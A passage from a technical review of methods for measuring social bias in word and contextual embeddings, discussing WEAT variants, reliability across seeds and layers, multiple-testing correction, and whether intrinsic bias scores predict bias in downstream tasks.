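Aribandi and colleagues suggest that this happens because training optimizes BERT's predictions but leaves the directions of its vectors largely unconstrained. They advise researchers to draw conclusions only about the particular copy they tested. This matters for work on removing bias, where SEAT is still in use. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses it partly because it is popular. If a treatment lowers a model's SEAT score by 0.3, and retraining the untreated model can shift the score just as far, the drop is weak evidence that the treatment worked.

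Bias scores from static vectors are more repeatable. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained GloVe and skip-gram with 32 random seeds each on three collections of text. For most words, gender bias scores were consistent across seeds, with a reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Scores for rare words were more often unreliable. The larger problem was that three formulas for gender bias agreed poorly on the scores of individual words, although their overall correlations were between 0.84 and 0.92.

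### SD-WEAT

Gray and colleagues tried to make WEAT less dependent on one pair of attribute lists. Their variant, SD-WEAT, works as follows:

1. Keep the target words, such as the men's and women's names, and pool the two attribute lists.
2. Draw four attribute words at random and split them into two pairs.
3. Compute WEAT's effect size d with these two pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 effect sizes.
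5. Take their standard deviation as the bias score.

One draw might compare *salary* and *office* with *home* and *wedding*, which gives a high positive d if the vectors contain the stereotype. Swapping the two pairs gives an equally large negative d. The effect sizes therefore average close to zero but vary widely. If the names are only weakly associated with careers and families, the effect sizes should vary less.

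To judge whether the spread is unusual, Gray and colleagues ran 10,000 tests with attribute words drawn at random from GloVe's dictionary, in 100 groups of 100. Each group has its own standard deviation. If μ is the average of these 100 values and σ is their standard deviation, the SD-WEAT score x converts to

z = (x − μ) / σ

and the p-value follows from z. On career and family, GloVe scored 1.35 (p < 0.001), while BERT scored 0.17 (p > 0.99).

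Testing against random attribute words is the most useful addition to a single WEAT score. WEAT's p-value measures how often other divisions of the target words would score at least as high, while SD-WEAT's measures how often arbitrary attribute words would. In GloVe, the test of math, arts and gender has a WEAT score of 1.06 (p = 0.02), but its SD-WEAT score is 0.69 with p > 0.99. Random dictionary words produced a wider spread than the gender words did.

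However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the real attribute words. With eight career and eight family words, both pairs contain the same number of career words in 36% of all possible draws. In those draws, the contrast between career and family cancels out. This narrows the spread for the real attribute words but not for random dictionary words, which have no such contrast.

SD-WEAT seems less sensitive to the choice of word list. Two of the original WEAT tests use the same names with different pleasant and unpleasant words. In GloVe, these tests give scores of 1.50 and 1.28 with WEAT, and 0.96 and 0.98 with SD-WEAT. SD-WEAT also varied less than WEAT when Gray and colleagues retrained each type of model nine times. But SD-WEAT scores are standard deviations, which can't be negative, so their range is about half that of WEAT scores, and they would vary less for that reason alone.

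The bigger drawback is that SD-WEAT doesn't show the direction of a bias. It gives the same score to a model that links men with careers and to one that links women with careers, so it can't be used to detect a change of sign, the most serious kind of disagreement between extraction methods. Although SD-WEAT is a standard deviation, it also doesn't measure the uncertainty of the original WEAT score.

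### The number of tests

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on unbiased vectors and counts p < 0.05 as significant, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Trying several extraction methods adds more chances of such a result. Eight tests with two kinds of text, three kinds of pooling and 13 layers give 624 scores for a single model.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which May and colleagues used, limits this risk. It ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that result and all the remaining ones count as not significant. Husse and Spitz left the correction out to stay comparable with studies that hadn't used it, and set a stricter threshold of 0.01. Their main comparison has 120 cosine-based scores, so about one would pass that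 threshold by chance if there were no bias anywhere.

The correction assumes that each p-value is valid. It can't fix one that is low only because every name appeared in eight templates or 10,000 draws.

### A procedure for reporting a score

Delobelle and colleagues point out that the choice of templates, word lists and embeddings remains subjective. A measurer can't avoid making these choices, but can make them before seeing the results and then show how much they matter:

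1. Write down one main extraction method, the word lists and a rule for excluding methods that fail a control test. Do this before computing any social bias score.
2. Check the software. The code should give 1.81 for career and family on the original GloVe vectors. For a transformer, print the tokens of one sentence, which would have exposed the ELMo error at once.
3. Run the plausible alternatives, including a second word list.
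4. Repeat the main method with newly sampled sentences and, where other training runs of the model exist, on those too.
5. Correct the main method's p-values for the number of social tests.
6. Report the main score, the range over the alternatives and every change of sign.

The following scores are invented for illustration. The measurer has chosen the target-token vector from natural sentences at layer 4 as the main method and decided to exclude any method that scores below 0.5 on the flowers and insects test.

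| Extraction method (invented scores) | Flowers and insects | Career and family, names | Career and family, group terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target token, natural sentences, layer 4 (main) | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Target token, natural sentences, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Target token, templates, layer 4 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Target token, templates, layer 12 | 0.90 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| [CLS], templates, layer 12 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

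The [CLS] vector fails the control, so the rule excludes it, but its scores stay in the published table. The other four methods give eight career and family scores, from −0.12 to 0.70, with one change of sign. The main score, 0.62, is the second highest, and the median is about 0.40. A reader who saw only the main score would think the association is stronger and more certain than it is.

Suppose the researcher also ran two other gender tests with the main method, and the p-values are 0.004 for career and family, 0.03 for science and arts, and 0.04 for math and arts. The Holm–Bonferroni thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, in that order. Career and family is significant because 0.004 is below 0.017. Science and arts isn't, because 0.03 is above 0.025. The procedure stops there, so math and arts isn't significant either, even though 0.04 is below 0.05.

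The grid also shows which comparisons with other studies would be fair. All four target-token scores are lower at layer 12 than at layer 4, by between 0.21 and 0.50. If another study reported 0.40 for a different model at layer 12, the matching score would be 0.35, so comparing the 0.40 with the 0.62 and calling the other model less biased would be a mistake.

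## Checking that a score predicts anything beyond the vectors

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still not measure what it's supposed to. For example, WEAT's career and family score on the original GloVe vectors is 1.81. If the score were that high only because the men's names and the career words shared an irrelevant property, such as being common, it would be just as repeatable, but it wouldn't be evidence of a stereotype.

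Researchers can check a bias score's validity in three ways. First, they can test whether it detects known associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, or compare word scores with people's ratings. Second, they can compare the scores with data from outside the model, such as the share of women in each occupation. Third, they can test whether the scores predict what a model does in a task. This last check tests whether intrinsic bias (the usual term for bias in a model's vectors or word predictions) predicts extrinsic bias (bias in a task the model performs).

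The most important check depends on the purpose. A historian who uses vectors to study old newspapers needs the second check, while a company that wants to know whether its software will treat applicants fairly needs the third.

### Bommasani and Liang's tests

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) took eight criteria for validity and reliability from the social sciences and applied them to measures of bias, including a new one of their own. Their measure works as follows for static vectors and two groups:

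1. Average the vectors of the words for each group, and those of the words for the concept being tested.
2. Take the cosine between the concept and each group.
3. Divide each cosine by the sum of the two, which gives each group a share.
4. Add up the absolute differences between these shares and a reference chosen by the researcher, such as one half each.

If *nurse* has a cosine of 0.3 with the female words and 0.2 with the male words, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the bias is 0.2. If a researcher instead used the actual share of women among nurses as the reference, vectors that matched the labour market would count as unbiased.

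Unlike WEAT's d, this measure shrinks when vectors are anisotropic. If a shared direction raised the two cosines to 0.9 and 0.8, the same gap of 0.1 would give a bias of only 0.06.

Bommasani and Liang handle contextual vectors in two ways. The first averages each word's vectors into an aggregated embedding. In the second, people read a sample of passages and label which gender, if any, each passage associates with the word. A linear classifier learns to predict these labels from the word's contextual vectors, and the measure counts the classifier's predictions on new passages. Both methods use BERT-base's last layer and English Wikipedia.

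For a check with known answers, they measured occupations that are strongly associated with one gender, plus two words that state it. Scores run from −0.5 (entirely male) to 0.5 (entirely female):

| Word | Human readers | GloVe | BERT, averaged | BERT, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.373 | 0.114 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| carpenter | −0.500 | −0.050 | −0.020 | −0.384 |
| librarian | −0.105 | 0.124 | −0.003 | −0.333 |
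| businessman | −0.500 | −0.145 | −0.056 | −0.232 |
| businesswoman | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.058 | 0.500 |

The averaged BERT vectors mostly get the direction right but not the size. They score *businesswoman* as slightly less female than *nurse*. All their scores are close to zero, which anisotropy in the last layer would explain.

Librarians are associated with women in GloVe and with men in the Wikipedia-based measures. Bommasani and Liang attribute the male association to Wikipedia mostly mentioning holders of senior posts, who were historically men. The human readers' score supports this, but the check isn't very strict because it accepts either a female or a male association.

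### Agreement with employment figures

Bommasani and Liang also compared several measures with US census data on 104 occupations. They correlated average bias in each decade of the twentieth century with the labour statistics for that decade, and then did the same for individual occupations in 2010. These are the Spearman correlations for gender:

| Measure | By decade, 1900–2000 | By occupation, 2010 |
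|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| WEAT (Caliskan and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Difference of cosines (Garg and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gender direction (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Average cosine (Manzini and colleagues) | −0.65 | 0.19 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on about ten data points and any two quantities that changed steadily over the century would correlate. In the second column, which has 104 occupations, both WEAT and the difference of cosines did better than the new measure. The average cosine did badly in both columns, probably because it doesn't compare the groups.

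All these figures come from static word2vec vectors, and the occupational check by Charlesworth and colleagues also used static vectors. Ge and colleagues compared transformers with census data, and the result depended on the layer. There is therefore decent evidence that cosines in static vectors track employment, but much less for any particular way of extracting vectors from BERT.

The reliability tests have a similar gap because they varied the word lists and distance formula but not the layer. Cutting the group word lists to three words each left the averaged BERT scores highly correlated with the originals (0.90), and changing the distance formula made almost no difference.

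A further experiment suggests that bias in vectors may not carry over to a model's output. Bommasani and Liang compared GPT-2's training text, its last-layer vectors and 250,000 texts it had generated. Compared with the training text, the vectors were more gender-biased but the generated texts were slightly less so. Part of this difference could come from how bias was measured, since the researchers used a classifier for the vectors and counted words for the texts.

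### Occupation prediction in five models

Delobelle and colleagues tested whether intrinsic scores predict bias in the BiasInBios task, in which a model reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. The task's bias score is the gap between how often the model correctly predicts men's occupations and how often it correctly predicts women's. They trained BERT-base, BERT-large, multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base on the task.

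They then correlated the task scores with several intrinsic scores across the five models. The correlation was −0.80 for Tan and Celis's target-token vectors in templates, −0.74 for SEAT's [CLS] vectors, and −0.53 for single-word vectors averaged over the first four layers. For two measures that use probabilities instead of vectors, the correlations were below 0.5 in absolute value.

Five models are too few to establish much. With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant, and the 95% interval for −0.80 runs from about −0.99 to 0.28. The sample is also too small to interpret the target token's lead over [CLS]. The models aren't independent, since four of them are versions of BERT. Each measure also kept its original templates and word lists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of vector.

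The negative sign of the correlation is also a problem. Delobelle and colleagues say it is expected because the task score rises with bias. But SEAT and target-token scores normally rise with stereotyping too, so a valid measure should correlate positively with the task score. Unless one of the scores was reversed before the analysis, a correlation of −0.80 would mean that models with stronger stereotypes in their vectors tend to show less gender bias on the task.

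Delobelle and colleagues' advice is hard to reconcile with these results. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures, yet they also recommend one like Tan and Celis's because it seems to correlate with at least one task. Their preprint used only BiasInBios. For the final version, they added two scores for how models interpret pronouns and found no tangible evidence that intrinsic bias is related to extrinsic bias. The safest part of their advice is to test the task itself.

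### Static vectors and matched word lists

The best-known negative result comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, made versions with more and less bias, and used each version in two kinds of software, one that detected hate speech and one that resolved pronouns in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." They measured bias in the pronoun software as the drop in performance when the pronoun went against the stereotype, as when *she* replaces *he* in that sentence.

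WEAT correlated moderately with pronoun bias for word2vec but not for fastText, and no relationship held across all the tasks and languages. Because the vectors were static, the only extraction choice that could explain the weak result is the algorithm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggested that fastText's word pieces made its behaviour less predictable.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) points to the word lists instead. It notes that the pronoun task is about occupations, while WEAT's lists cover careers and families or school subjects. Katô and Miyao made 45 sets of vectors for each comparison. When they ran WEAT with the task's own occupations and pronouns, its correlation with pronoun bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, and fastText did as well as word2vec. With the career and family lists (using words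 such as *man* and *woman* instead of names), the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.09.

However, Katô and Miyao also changed how they altered the vectors. In the successful comparison, they strengthened or weakened links between words taken from the pronoun task, which should move both scores together. This shows that WEAT can detect a change that also affects the task, but not that it would predict differences between unaltered vectors. Matched lists didn't help much with hate speech, where WEAT's correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33.

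### Contextual vectors and matched text

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) ran CEAT on 19 transformers in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They kept CEAT's original settings, which use top-layer vectors of words in Reddit comments, and measured how much its scores varied between groups. They compared this with the variation between groups in tasks such as detecting toxic comments and completing sentences. Most correlations between the two were weak.

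The choice of words mattered here too. For gender, CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text was 0.21 when it used the usual pleasant and unpleasant words, and 0.91 when it used words typical of toxic and harmless comments. But for race, the new words lowered the correlation with the sentiment of generated text from 0.67 to −0.18.

A different extraction method might have changed these results. The 19 models include several versions of GPT-2, whose top-layer vectors failed CEAT's control tests. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether using lower layers or whitened vectors would change the models' ranking.

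In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov trained one model, RoBERTa, on pronoun resolution and on occupation prediction, with and without changes to the training data meant to reduce bias. They compared CEAT with a classifier that measured how easily gender could be recovered from the vectors. For pronoun resolution, the classifier's score explained 82% of the variation in the main bias score and CEAT explained 25%. For occupation prediction, CEAT never explained more than 8% of the variation in any bias score.

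The classifier had an advantage because it used vectors from the same sentences as the task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the occupation analysis with the classifier's score measured on a different dataset, and the relationship nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). CEAT may therefore have done poorly partly because its sentences were unrelated to the task. Running it on the biographies, with the vector the occupation classifier takes as input, would be a fairer test.

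Task scores can also mislead. When Orgad and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, one measure of task bias fell from 0.76 to 0.32. They then retrained only the final classification layer on the original biographies, and the measure rose back to 0.70. The first task score did not show that the vectors still contained the information needed to restore most of the bias.

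### Recent results

Later studies still disagree. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier work found weak links between bias in a model and bias in its task results when researchers trained the model further for the task, and stronger links when they prompted it or had it summarise text. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that bias transfers from pretrained models to prompted tasks when the same metric measures both. Because that metric also works on a task's answers, it presumably doesn't need extracted vectors, so the result supports a link between model and task but doesn't support WEAT.

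Jeliński and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence that bias measured in vectors predicts bias in a model's output. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original version, averaging the last-layer vectors of all tokens. In 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, groups whose vectors had moved towards negative sentences also tended to fare worse in the model's output. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.84, and the smallest model, Gemma, had the weakest results.

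Most of the models were blends of a harmless and a harmful version, so anything that changed steadily between the two would correlate with bias. The relationship also held in 21 separately trained models, which is therefore useful evidence. The correlations used the anchor-based score, which detected rising bias better than the SEAT-based score on two of the three benchmarks. Using vectors from another layer might have strengthened or weakened the correlations.

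*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found no such link between associations and decisions in eight chat models. The study used Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite. Each model divided 100 points among outcomes, such as more and less prestigious universities, based on the surname alone. It also scored applicants who were identical except for their names. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status outcomes 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for applicants hardly changed.

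Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the effects on decisions were so small that there was little to predict. But a poor extraction method can't explain the result, because the study used the models' answers, not vectors.

### A score without extracted vectors

The probability score of Kurita and colleagues, described earlier, avoids extraction. For the target word *he* and the attribute *programmer*, the formula is

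association = log(p₁ / p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability of *he* in "_ is a programmer", and p₂ is its probability in "_ is a _". The bias score is the association for *he* minus the association for *she*.

Dividing by p₂ corrects for how common each pronoun is in that kind of sentence. According to Delobelle and colleagues, BERT gives *He* a probability of 62% and *She* 32% in "_ is a doctor", which looks strongly biased. Suppose that with *doctor* hidden, the probabilities were 50% and 25%. The associations would then be log(0.62/0.50) = 0.22 and log(0.32/0.25) = 0.25, so the word *doctor* would slightly favour *she*.

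Kurita and colleagues turned these scores into effect sizes and compared them with WEAT on GloVe and on BERT's last layer. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.01 level:

| Test | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, BERT | Probabilities, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Math, arts and gender | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Science, arts and gender | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |
| Flowers and insects | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
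| Race, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |

They conclude that the probability score is more sensitive. The difference in effect size is large only for career and family, and on the race test the probability score is lower than WEAT's on BERT but still significant. One reason may be that the significance tests differ. WEAT re-divides the target words, few of which were left after words outside BERT's vocabulary were removed, while the probability method re-divides the attribute words.

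They also checked the score against a pronoun task. A classifier using BERT's vectors was more likely to decide that a pronoun referred to neither of two named people when the pronoun was female (13.9%) than when it was male (11.5%). This happened more often in texts on topics that the probability score linked with men. The correlation was only 0.21, though they describe the relationship as strong.

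The main objection to the method is that it is unstable for rare words. A name such as *Latisha* has a very low probability in almost any blank, so a tiny change in p₁ or p₂ can greatly alter their ratio. Husse and Spitz encountered the same problem in their replication.

Kurita and colleagues acknowledge choosing common target words partly to avoid large variance in the probabilities. The race test used *black* and *white* instead of names, and the career and family test used the six gender words mentioned earlier. The 1.13 in the table therefore shows that BERT links careers with men in general, but the test didn't measure whether the same holds for names like John and Amy.
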